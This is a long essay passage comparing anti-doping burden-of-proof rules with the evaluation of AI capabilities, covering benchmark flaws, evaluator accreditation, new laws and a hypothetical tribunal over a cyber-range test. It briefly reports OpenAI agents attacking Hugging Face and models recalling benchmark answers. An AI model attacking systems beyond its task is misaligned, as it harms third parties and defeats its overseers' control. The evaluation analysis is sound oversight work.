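WADA responded by adding a second presumption to the 2015 Code as Article 3.2.1, and the presumption of compliance moved to Article 3.2.2. Under Article 3.2.1, a tribunal presumes that an analytical method or decision limit is scientifically valid if WADA approved it after consulting the relevant scientific community and it has been peer reviewed. The athlete can rebut this by proving on the balance of probability that the method or limit is not valid. Before this change, in Veerpalu's case, FIS had to prove validity.

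An athlete making this challenge must first notify WADA and explain the basis for it. Within ten days of receiving the notice and the case file, WADA may join the case as a party, make submissions as a non-party or provide evidence in some other way. If the case is before CAS, CAS must appoint a scientific expert to assist the panel if WADA asks for one, but the article does not give the athlete the same right.

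The right to intervene fixes a problem. WADA was not a party to Veerpalu's case, and FIS had to explain calculations it had not made. It makes sense to bring in the body that can explain them, and to spare small federations from each having to prove the same method again. But the athlete then faces a second opponent with far more data, and has to disprove a limit using information that WADA holds. Diathesopoulou thought the presumption might give athletes a fairer chance because of its conditions, but also that it might be an "illusion of fairness".

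One of those conditions did not last. The table compares the relevant parts of the last three Codes.

| Provision | 2015 | 2021 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a tribunal presumes a method valid | WADA approval after consultation, and peer review | WADA approval after consultation, or peer review | As in 2021 |
| Departure that shifts the burden | One that could reasonably have caused the finding | Same | Same |
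| Comment on the athlete's burden on causation | No separate standard explained | "Somewhat lower" than balance of probability | As in 2021 |
| Comment on "fundamental" breaches | None | None | Added |

The change from "and" to "or" would have mattered to Veerpalu. His panel had no evidence that the decision limits had been peer reviewed, so the 2015 presumption would not have covered them and FIS would still have had to prove them valid. Under the 2021 wording, WADA's approval after consultation would have been enough for the presumption to apply. Veerpalu would then have had to show that the limits were probably invalid, and the panel's remark that they were not necessarily wrong suggests he would have failed. The 2021 text allows an athlete to argue that WADA never properly consulted anyone, but the athlete must notify WADA of that argument too.

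For some substances, WADA tells laboratories not to report a finding below a minimum level. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* keeps a rule from 2021 that athletes cannot contest the choice of level. They also cannot argue in their defence that the true concentration may have been below it, because the laboratory only has to estimate the concentration.

### The lighter burden on causation

The wording of the presumption of compliance has hardly changed since 2009, but panels had trouble with the phrase "could reasonably have caused". In one paragraph, the Veerpalu panel required the athlete to show that the departure had more likely than not led to a false positive. In the next, it required him to show only that the departure more likely than not "could have" done so. An athlete who met the first version would already have proved the finding wrong, leaving the organisation little to answer.

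The 2021 comment rejects that version. It says that once the athlete has proved the departure on the balance of probability, the burden on causation is "somewhat lower". An athlete can therefore meet it with an explanation that is realistic but less likely than not. The panel decides how much less likely the explanation can be. The comment also repeats the 2009 requirement that the organisation meet the higher standard of comfortable satisfaction.

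### "Fundamental" breaches

Under a new comment in the 2027 Code, an athlete who argues that a breach was so "fundamental" that the result cannot stand must also show that the breach could reasonably have caused the finding. The comment is attached to Article 3.2.3, which deals mainly with standards other than the ISL, but it covers laboratories too because it refers to "any International Standard". The Sport Integrity Commission has copied it into New Zealand's rules for 2027.

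The comment names no earlier decision, but it rules out several arguments that athletes had used with some success. The panel in *FINA v. Oliva* had treated a serious departure as enough for an acquittal. The Jenkins panel had argued that strict liability for athletes called for strictness towards laboratories, and the summary of the Beijing award contains the same argument. The 2009 wording had already weakened these arguments by requiring a possible link between the departure and the finding. The comment also prevents panels from making an exception for the worst breaches.

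Article 3.2.3 takes the same approach when an athlete was never notified that the B sample would be opened. The athlete must show that the lack of notice could reasonably have caused the finding. The organisation can answer by showing, for example, that an independent witness watched the opening and the analysis and saw nothing irregular. This protects the accuracy of the result but gives little weight to the athlete's interest in being there.

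The comment disadvantages an athlete most when the breach has destroyed the evidence, as with the runs that LNDD's technicians overwrote. Under the 2027 Code, Landis could not argue that deleting data was too serious to excuse. Because the comment does not change the organisation's burden of proof, a panel troubled by this could still find that it had not proved the whole charge.

### Houlihan and the burrito

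The case of the American runner Shelby Houlihan shows how hard it remains to prove a departure. She gave a urine sample in Oregon in December 2020, and the Montreal laboratory found norandrosterone, the same breakdown product of nandrolone as in Jenkins's case, at about 7 nanograms per millilitre in the A sample and 7.8 in the B sample. Houlihan said the steroid must have come from a pork burrito she had eaten ten hours earlier. Uncastrated male pigs produce nandrolone naturally, and people who eat them can test positive.

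WADA's Technical Document on these steroids stated that the isotope test may be unable to show where the steroid came from after such a meal, because the animals' diets vary. If an athlete raised this explanation, the document said, it "may be established" by studying how the steroid left the body over time. Houlihan argued that the laboratory therefore had to do such a study and, without one, should have reported an atypical finding, which calls for further investigation and cannot support a charge.

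In the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2021/O/7977 World Athletics v. Shelby Houlihan*, the majority found no departure. It read "may be established" as giving the laboratory a choice. Houlihan also complained that the laboratory had not sought a second opinion on the isotope result, but the relevant document stated only that it "should", which the majority also read as optional. World Athletics was wrong to claim that CAS panels had consistently read "should" this way, since the Beijing panel had found a departure when a laboratory failed to keep records that it "should" have kept.

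The majority also relied on the isotope result. The norandrosterone differed from Houlihan's own reference steroids by 3.8 units, above the limit of 3. A difference of that size shows that the steroid did not come from her own body, but this is a poor answer to her argument, because a steroid from a pig would not have come from her body either.

World Athletics had better evidence against Houlihan's claim that the steroid came from a pork burrito. The steroid's isotope value was about −23, whereas steroid from pigs raised on American corn should have a value of about −19. In one study, volunteers ate up to 300 grams of meat from old boars, and the highest concentration in their urine, adjusted for dilution, was 2.4 nanograms per millilitre. Houlihan's adjusted concentration was more than twice that. An animal scientist put the chance of such meat entering the normal American pork supply at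 far less than 1 in 10,000. Houlihan received a four-year ban.

The case also shows some progress since Landis. By then the ISL let athletes benefit from a newer Technical Document if it was more favourable, and the panel tested the laboratory's work against the 2021 version that Houlihan preferred. The experts for both sides gave evidence together, as Larry Bowers had recommended. But one of World Athletics' experts, Christiane Ayotte, directed the laboratory whose work was in dispute, and the majority relied on her account of why the result was conclusive.

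Houlihan had also passed a lie-detector test. The 2027 Code states that such tests are not reliable analytical or scientific evidence, so passing one will do little to help an athlete's case.

### Bol and the second reading

In January 2023 the Australian runner Peter Bol learned that his A sample had tested positive for synthetic EPO, and the Code required his federation to suspend him. His B sample then came back as atypical, which Sport Integrity Australia said did not confirm the A result. Bol's suspension ended, and he never had to prove that the laboratory had departed from the rules. The agency kept the investigation open because an atypical finding is not a negative one.

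The EPO test produces an image that somebody has to interpret, since natural and synthetic EPO look similar. WADA had tried to prevent misreadings by requiring a second opinion. Sport Integrity Australia's *Statement on the Peter Bol matter* explained that a laboratory must get this opinion from a member of WADA's group of EPO experts before it reports a positive or atypical result. An expert should therefore have already supported the first positive.

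Sport Integrity Australia later asked another accredited laboratory and a WADA-recognised expert to look at the A sample, and they found it negative, ESPN reported. The New Daily's *Peter Bol ‘exonerated’ as anti-doping case is dropped* (2023) quoted the agency as saying the further analysis had led to "varying expert opinions". The agency closed the investigation of that sample in August 2023, and WADA agreed to assess the review process.

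Bol depended on the agency for this. According to The Conversation's *What went wrong in Peter Bol’s doping case*, an athlete can get the laboratory's data, photographs and documentation, but cannot take the leftover urine to another laboratory. Landis had asked to do that in 2007. Bol did have two independent laboratories review his documents.

If the B sample had confirmed the A result, neither presumption would have fitted Bol's complaint very well, because an analyst can misread an unclear image even when the laboratory follows the ISL and uses a valid method. Bol could have tried to show that the analyst had misapplied WADA's criteria, which would be a departure. Otherwise he would have had to argue that when competent experts disagree about an image, the organisation has not proved its case to the panel's comfortable satisfaction.

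## Accredited AI evaluators: what exists by December 2026

When Landis gave his sample in 2006, doping control already had accredited laboratories, a mandatory standard and a rule about who had to prove what. AI evaluation has only parts of this system. Several outside bodies test models for dangerous abilities, a few new laws mention independent assessors, and auditors can be accredited for related work. But none of the bodies that test the most capable models appears to be accredited to do so, and no law presumes that they tested a model properly.

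### From tasks to a finding

A capability threshold is usually a description in words, for example that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. Nobody can measure that directly, so the evaluator chooses tasks that stand in for the ability, has the model attempt them, and draws a conclusion from the score.

*SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes one such test step by step. The test consists of 500 programming problems and measures ordinary software skill rather than a dangerous ability, but it matters here because OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented it as relevant to the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities.

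Each task comes from a bug reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and the report, and has to fix the bug.

A language model only produces text, so the evaluator needs software, called a scaffold, that turns the text into actions. Epoch AI uses a simple loop in which the model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. After each turn, the scaffold shows the model how much is left of its limit of 2 million new tokens per task. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

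The evaluator also has to prevent cheating. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the project history from after the fault report, because that history includes the human programmer's repair.

Each task has two sets of automatic tests, which the model never sees. The first set fails on the faulty code and passes once the fault is fixed. The second set checks that the fix has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

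The number of attempts a model is allowed can determine whether it reaches a threshold. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt. Its chance of solving the task at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. The first figure is the better measure of the model's reliability, but the second may better indicate what a patient attacker could get out of it. Both figures are valid, so whoever sets the threshold has to specify which one counts.

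The last step, from the score to the finding, involves the most judgement. A model that solves 54 of 100 tasks scores above a threshold of 50 per cent, but the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the model's true rate could easily be below the threshold. More tasks would narrow the margin but would not show that the tasks represent the ability in question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want as "notoriously difficult" to construct.

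A low score is also ambiguous, since the model may lack the ability or the evaluator may have failed to elicit it. A high score is usually better evidence, provided the model worked out the answers and the tests checked them.

### What OpenAI found in its own benchmark

OpenAI had good reason to think SWE-bench Verified was sound. In 2024 it had hired software engineers to review 1,699 problems from an older collection. Three engineers checked each problem independently, and OpenAI kept only 500. Epoch AI had estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of these, or 25 to 50 problems, still contained errors.

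The true number was higher. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a second team checked any fault they found. They concluded that 59.4 per cent of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description. The percentages correspond to these numbers of problems:

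| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the repair | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for things the description never mentioned | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one problem, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`. The description did not give that name, so a model could write a correct repair, call the function something else and fail.

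OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems have no faults, 82 of the full 500, or 16.4 per cent, are flawed. If all 82 were impossible to solve fairly, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6 per cent. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent by then, so flawed problems may have caused many of their remaining failures.

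The audit was also limited because OpenAI examined only problems that a model often failed. It could find tests that reject correct repairs, but it was unlikely to find many that accept wrong ones, because those tests would mostly belong to the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently.

OpenAI's second finding concerns contamination, where a model has seen the test material during training. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest examples for leaks.

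OpenAI did not report what share of the 500 problems each model had seen, so nobody can simply subtract the effect of having seen them from a score. One clue to its size is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. If memory explains all 31, it added about 6 percentage points to the model's score.

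Bad tests lower a score, while contamination raises it. A developer disputing a finding that its model had crossed a threshold would therefore cite contamination, and somebody disputing a finding that the model was safely below the threshold would cite the bad tests. Both objections could be valid for the same score on the same benchmark.

With either fault, an evaluator could follow its procedure perfectly on all 500 problems and still report a misleading number. This problem is closer to Veerpalu's complaint about the decision limits than to Landis's complaints about LNDD, and a presumption that the evaluator followed the rules would not cover it.

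### The same model, tested differently

Evaluators can also get different scores from the same model and the same benchmark. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 problems, because the other 16 do not run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 when it tested GPT-5. Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models.

These omissions probably matter little. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out the 16 problems it dropped would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9 to 59.8 per cent. The largest possible difference is 3.2 percentage points, for a model that solves all 484 problems Epoch AI kept and none of the 16. That is very unlikely, since models have already solved 11 of the 16.

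The scaffold and the limits on the model matter more. In February 2026 Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, its token limits and the environment in which the code runs, then retested its main models. Their scores improved "significantly", and its main graph now leaves out results from before the change. Epoch AI does not say how much the scores rose or which of the three changes was responsible. The models had not changed, so one that scored just below a threshold in January could have scored above it in March.

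Even the wording of the instructions can affect a score. Epoch AI tells the model not to modify the project's tests. Without that instruction, the model might rename something the tests depend on while sensibly reorganising the code, and fail even though its repair was good.

Doping laboratories differed too, for example in how many metabolites had to exceed the limit for a positive result. But WADA set the limit, and the ISL fixed much of the rest. No outside authority sets the scaffold, token budget or number of attempts for an AI evaluator.

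### Who runs the tests

Governments run some of the main evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute tests new models before and after release, and in December 2026 it reported on the hacking ability of two OpenAI models. Its American counterpart, in the Department of Commerce, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under an arrangement described in JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*, developers give CAISI pre-release versions of their models, some with safeguards weakened or removed. This lets evaluators see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

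Independent groups include METR, a non-profit that studies how well models act on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. They depend on developers for access and sometimes for computing credits. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), OpenAI gave METR the computing credits used in the investigation, worth about $400,000. METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

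That does not show that METR's conclusions were wrong, and without such help an evaluator might have been unable to investigate at all. But a developer that pays for an inquiry can decline to fund another.

None of these four bodies appears to hold accreditation for capability testing. Their authority comes from their legal status, their reputation or the developers' willingness to work with them. A tribunal would therefore lack the kind of accreditation audit that the CAS panel relied on in Landis's case.

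### Is there an ISL for AI?

Nothing comparable to the ISL exists for capability tests. Several documents cover parts of the ground.

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard on which WADA built the ISL, applies to testing of any kind, so an AI evaluator could in principle seek accreditation under it. But it does not specify which tasks show that a model can help build a weapon or how many attempts the model should get, the kind of detail that WADA itself supplied for doping.

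ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its use or development of AI. An auditor working under the standard can certify that a developer has a sound process for assessing risk without testing a model. The word "accredited" can therefore mislead a tribunal, because a firm may hold genuine accreditation in AI auditing that is unrelated to the finding in dispute.

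Evaluators and auditors have also begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators that includes METR, has published a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which covers evaluators' independence, access to models and openness about their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a scheme from the American accountants' institute and the company AIUC that combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Desai runs an audit firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules about who may do this work. But she makes a good point that an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope can produce a favourable report that covers very little.

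*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, calls the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2023 risk framework the only generally recognised one. This overlooks the international standards. The framework is also voluntary and covers how organisations manage risk in general, so a tribunal could not use it to determine whether an evaluator had run a test correctly.

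The US government has its own framework for vetting the most capable models before release, but in August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies knew the details. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to release the framework.

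The contamination of SWE-bench Verified shows why evaluators may want to keep test tasks secret, but that reason applies much less to rules about records, repeat runs and disclosure. Landis and the members of the public helping him could at least read the ISL. A developer disputing a result under an unpublished framework might know the rules from taking part, but outside experts would have little to check the evaluator's work against.

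### Europe: presumptions that help the developer

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains several presumptions, including one that resembles the Code's but protects developers instead of laboratories. Under Article 40, a general-purpose model that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal obligations that the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request and that the EU then lists in its Official Journal.

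For now, Article 40 has little effect on capability testing. The Commission's request to the standards bodies covered high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and no harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to be in place. Until there is one, developers can rely on a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Following the code does not create the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

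Article 32 is closer to the doping rule. Under the Act, outside organisations called "notified bodies" assess certain high-risk systems. If a body shows that it meets the relevant harmonised standards, the law presumes that it satisfies the Act's requirements for notified bodies, including independence and competence. But that presumption covers only the organisation's fitness to do the work, while the Code's extends to the work on a particular sample. Notified bodies also do not decide whether a general-purpose model has dangerous capabilities.

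For those models, Article 51 of the Act presumes "high-impact capabilities", which bring stricter rules, if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer may argue that its model exceptionally does not pose the risks in question, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. This presumption shifts a burden onto the developer, but it is based on the amount of computing and involves no evaluator.

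Developers of such models must evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The Commission's AI Office can also run its own evaluation under Article 92, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to The Next Web, presumably to the scientific panel the Act provides for. The Act creates no presumption that an evaluation by the AI Office or its experts is correct. If one led to a fine, the developer could challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

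### State laws in America

An early version of California's bill SB 813, summarised by Plural Policy, would have given outside assessments presumptive force. If someone sued a developer over injury or property damage and an approved private body had certified the model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the plaintiff would have had to prove otherwise. A later version, analysed by a California Assembly committee, dropped this presumption. It would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI, a role that could have become similar to WADA's with the ISL.

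The legislature passed neither idea. The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and the enacted text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By 1 January 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organisations". The agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. Developers do not have to hire these organisations. The organisations may accept payment from developers at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

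SB 813 deals with evidence in a single sentence. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a court may consider the audit and decide how much weight it deserves. The sentence concerns claims by injured people, so it would mostly help a developer that had passed an audit. It does not address a developer's challenge to an adverse finding.

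SB 813 largely lets the applicant choose its methods, but requires it to list the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. A developer that later wanted to prove that an evaluator departed from the rules might have only the evaluator's own plan to compare the work with. The Landis panels did not settle whether a laboratory that breaks its own procedure has departed from the rules.

A companion law is stricter about who may sell audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that a developer needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must follow independence rules and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Registration is weaker evidence than accreditation, because it shows that the state knows who the auditor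 is and can remove it for misconduct, while an accreditation body examines whether a laboratory can do the test.

Illinois has gone further in requiring frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, under SB 315, also signed in 2026. The Transparency Coalition lists the law's duties about access, record-keeping and publication, but mentions no presumption that the auditor is right. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether to license auditors.

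### The federal bill

The most detailed American proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is not law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with support from both parties, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before a House committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Department of Commerce license verification organisations and would require the largest developers to hire one. These are developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The organisation would report at least every six months on whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risks well enough. It would have a right to unredacted records and would have to disclose any limits on its access.

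Some of this resembles doping control. The department would set minimum requirements for assessments and could revoke a licence if an organisation seriously failed to follow its own plan, or if technology had made its methods obsolete. It could also order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding. That is a little like testing a B sample, though the bill does not require a different organisation to carry out the further assessment.

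But the bill does not presume that a licensed organisation's findings are correct. Instead, it makes the organisation immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the person suing would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

The bill's rules on proof are in its emergency provisions. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the developer, with immediate effect, to stop using or releasing the model. The developer could ask for a hearing, with a decision required within 30 days. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and would bear the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supported it.

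On paper, a developer would be better off than Landis, who had to prove a departure from the rules first and had no right to LNDD's operating procedures. But the Secretary has to disclose only what the Secretary relied on. If the evaluator discarded some runs without mentioning them, the developer might not learn of them. Christopher Campbell made the same complaint about LNDD's overwritten files. The Secretary could also choose the hearing officer. If the Secretary then made the order final, a court could set it aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, which is a much narrower review than an athlete gets from CAS.

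The bill would also stop states from enforcing laws that place new obligations on developers in this area. That would probably end the annual audits in Illinois. It would affect California's two laws less, because SB 813 places no obligations on developers and AB 1405 mainly regulates auditors.

In a White House accord of 29 September 2026, some of the largest AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check their safeguards. As Desai points out, the accord does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both honor the accord with assessments of very different quality.

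## How much deference should an AI evaluator's finding receive?

No tribunal appears to have ruled yet on a contested finding that an AI model crossed a capability threshold. A test that the UK AI Security Institute published on 1 December 2026 suggests what such a dispute could involve. The institute reported both a dangerous ability and a mistake in its own set-up that had given the models a head start.

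### The Zero Energy test

The institute tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre, a government body, reviewed the design. In earlier ranges the institute had left a weak spot for models to find. It left none in Zero Energy because it wanted to know whether a model could find its own way through a well-designed network, as it explained in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

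The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.

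The mistake was a misconfiguration that, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they effectively began like an attacker who already has a foothold. The next version of the range will test starting from outside and starting from a foothold separately, which suggests that the present results do not separate the two.

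OpenAI does not dispute the finding. In its system card, it rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI assigns that tier to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems or, given only a general goal, "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets." The institute said its results supported the rating, particularly on novel attacks.

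Suppose instead that OpenAI denied that the model was Critical, and that a regulator relied on the institute's finding to impose stricter rules. Suppose also that the institute was accredited to run such tests, and that a written standard required evaluators to start the model where the test design specified. None of this is true today, but these assumptions let us apply the doping rules.

### Three positions

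Published work on AI evaluation has barely addressed who should have to prove what. The American bills of 2026 come closest, though their sponsors had other disputes in mind. The arguments for each position must therefore come mainly from the doping cases.

Under a strong presumption, a tribunal would treat an accredited evaluator as the Code treats an accredited laboratory, and the developer would have to prove a fault. An early version of California's SB 813 similarly gave legal force to an approved body's certificate, though for the developer's benefit. The best argument for a strong presumption is that a large developer is far richer than the evaluator, whereas an athlete is usually weaker than the body prosecuting the case. If the evaluator had to prove every setting of every run, the developer could keep it in hearings for months while the model stayed in use. Landis's case took almost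 two years from the sample to the final award. The developer also has its own copy of the evidence, which no athlete ever had. If it thinks a test was faulty, it can run a better one on the same model and show the tribunal the result.

With no presumption, the regulator would have to prove that the evaluator's work was sound, as a party does with ordinary expert evidence. The emergency hearing in the FRONTIER Act, the pending federal bill, would work roughly this way. The argument for this approach is that a presumption is fair when the presumed fact normally follows from the proven one. WADA could point to audits and to the test samples it sends to laboratories. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI evaluators usually set up their tests correctly, and the Zero Energy mistake is not the only recent one. Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability,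 said in November 2026 that a configuration error had given models internet access during evaluations, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Two mistakes do not establish an error rate, but a presumption requires some reason to think the rate is low. Proof should also be easier than in a doping laboratory, because a computer can record every command and setting without a technician signing for anything.

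Under a conditional presumption, the tribunal would presume in each case that the evaluator had followed the rules only if it had disclosed its settings and the logs of every run, including discarded ones, and somebody else could repeat the test on a stored copy of the model. Otherwise, the regulator would have to prove everything. The evaluators' voluntary standard AEF-1 covers openness, and the FRONTIER Act would let the government order a new assessment to reproduce a finding, but neither ties the burden of proof to openness or reproducibility. The best argument for doing so comes from LNDD, which kept the presumption even though its technicians had overwritten isotope runs that nobody could then examine. A conditional presumption would have given the laboratory a strong reason to save those runs.

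A developer could try to abuse this condition by refusing access to the model and then complaining that nobody could repeat the test. Article 3.2.5 of WADA's 2027 Code addresses a similar tactic: a panel may draw an inference against an athlete who refuses to appear at the hearing and answer questions. A tribunal could do the same to a developer that refuses a rerun.

Secrecy is a harder problem. The Zero Energy logs presumably contain working attacks on a hardened network, including what Thesis9 quotes the institute as calling "original and experimental security research". Showing the developer the logs would add little danger from such attacks, because it could get similar ones from its own model. But the developer could train its next model on the logs, which would spoil a test range that took five months to build. Experts bound to confidentiality could read the logs for the developer,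 though it would then have to trust their account.

### The extra access under the 2003 and 2027 rules

Under the 2003 wording, the developer would first have to prove only a departure from the standard, which would be easy because the institute has already admitted the misconfiguration. The regulator would then have to prove, to the tribunal's comfortable satisfaction, that the extra access did not cause the finding.

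Under the 2027 wording, the developer would also have to show that the access "could reasonably have caused" the finding. It probably could, because a model that starts behind some of the defences has fewer to get past. So the regulator would probably bear the burden under both versions.

The two versions would treat GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run differently. If the standard required 12 completed runs, stopping at 11 would depart from it, and under the 2003 text the regulator would have to prove that the departure was harmless. Under the 2027 text the developer's challenge would fail, because a fault that stopped one run cannot have made the other 11 succeed. Even if the institute had discarded a failure, as the developer might suspect, the model would still have succeeded 11 times out of 12.

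How much the misconfiguration matters depends largely on what the regulator says the model can do. It is a serious objection to a finding that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened network from outside, but not to a finding that the model can take over such a network from a foothold, since the access is then part of the test. OpenAI's wording does not clearly match either finding. An "end-to-end" attack naturally includes getting in, but the definition does not specify where the attacker starts. A tribunal would have to interpret "end-to-end" before deciding whether the departure mattered.

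The regulator would probably point to GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably had the same extra access and still failed every time, so the access alone was not enough to solve the range. Sol's failures resemble the control urine in a doping test, which shows that the procedure doesn't turn every sample positive. But the developer would argue that Astra could not have solved the range without the access, and Sol's failures are not evidence against that.

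GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in a row do not remove the fault in the test, because all 12 runs began from the same misconfigured starting point. They do make luck a poor explanation. A model with a 78 per cent chance of success on each run would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5 per cent of the time (0.78¹² = 0.05), so Astra's true rate is probably higher than 78 per cent.

### What the logs and a rerun would have to show

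The logs could settle the matter quickly if they show, for each run, which systems the model contacted, in what order, and which of those contacts the intended set-up would have blocked. A run in which the model never used the extra access, or anything it learned through it, is in effect a valid test from the intended starting point. One successful run of this kind would be good evidence that the model has the ability, though a threshold that requires reliable success would need more evidence.

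If the model used the extra access in all 12 runs, the logs would not show whether it could have succeeded without that access, since a model might take an easier route even when it could manage a harder one.

The regulator would then need a rerun. The institute, or preferably another evaluator, would correct the misconfiguration and keep everything else the same, including the stored version of the model, the disabled safeguards, the instructions, the tools, and the limits on time and tokens. The table gives three invented outcomes.

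| Successes in 12 corrected runs | What the tribunal could conclude |
|---|---|
| 12 | The model did not need the extra access, and the finding stands |
| 3 | The model can get in without the access, but much less reliably, so the result depends on how much reliability the threshold requires |
| 0 | The access probably caused the finding, and the regulator has not met its burden |

Even if the model failed all 12 runs, it might still have the ability, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail 12 times in a row about 28 per cent of the time. But at this stage the regulator has the burden of proof, so the doubt would help the developer, as doubt about the growth hormone limits helped Veerpalu.

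If nobody had kept the model or the logs, the regulator would have to look for other evidence. The Code allows proof "by any reliable means, including admissions", and OpenAI's own Critical rating would be an obvious admission. A second evaluator's results could also help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model solved 86 of 226 challenges in the company's FrontierCyber tests, which use real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Those tests did not share Zero Energy's misconfiguration, but they are weaker corroboration than the two laboratories provided in Jenkins's case, because they covered the earlier of the two Astra models and measured success on separate challenges, not the takeover of a whole network.

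### A stored model as a B sample

Rerunning a stored model resembles testing a B sample, because it lets both sides examine the same material again. In some ways it is a better check, since urine runs out and decays, while anyone with a model's files can make as many exact copies as they like. Several evaluators could therefore test the same model at the same time.

Custody is the weak point, because the developer normally keeps the model, whereas the laboratory keeps an athlete's B bottle. To guard against a switch, the evaluator could compute a hash of the model's files when it first tests them. A hash is a short code that will almost certainly change if anybody alters the files, so it serves the same purpose as the seal and code number on a bottle. The evaluator would also have to store its scaffold, its instructions and the range itself, because the result depends on all of them.

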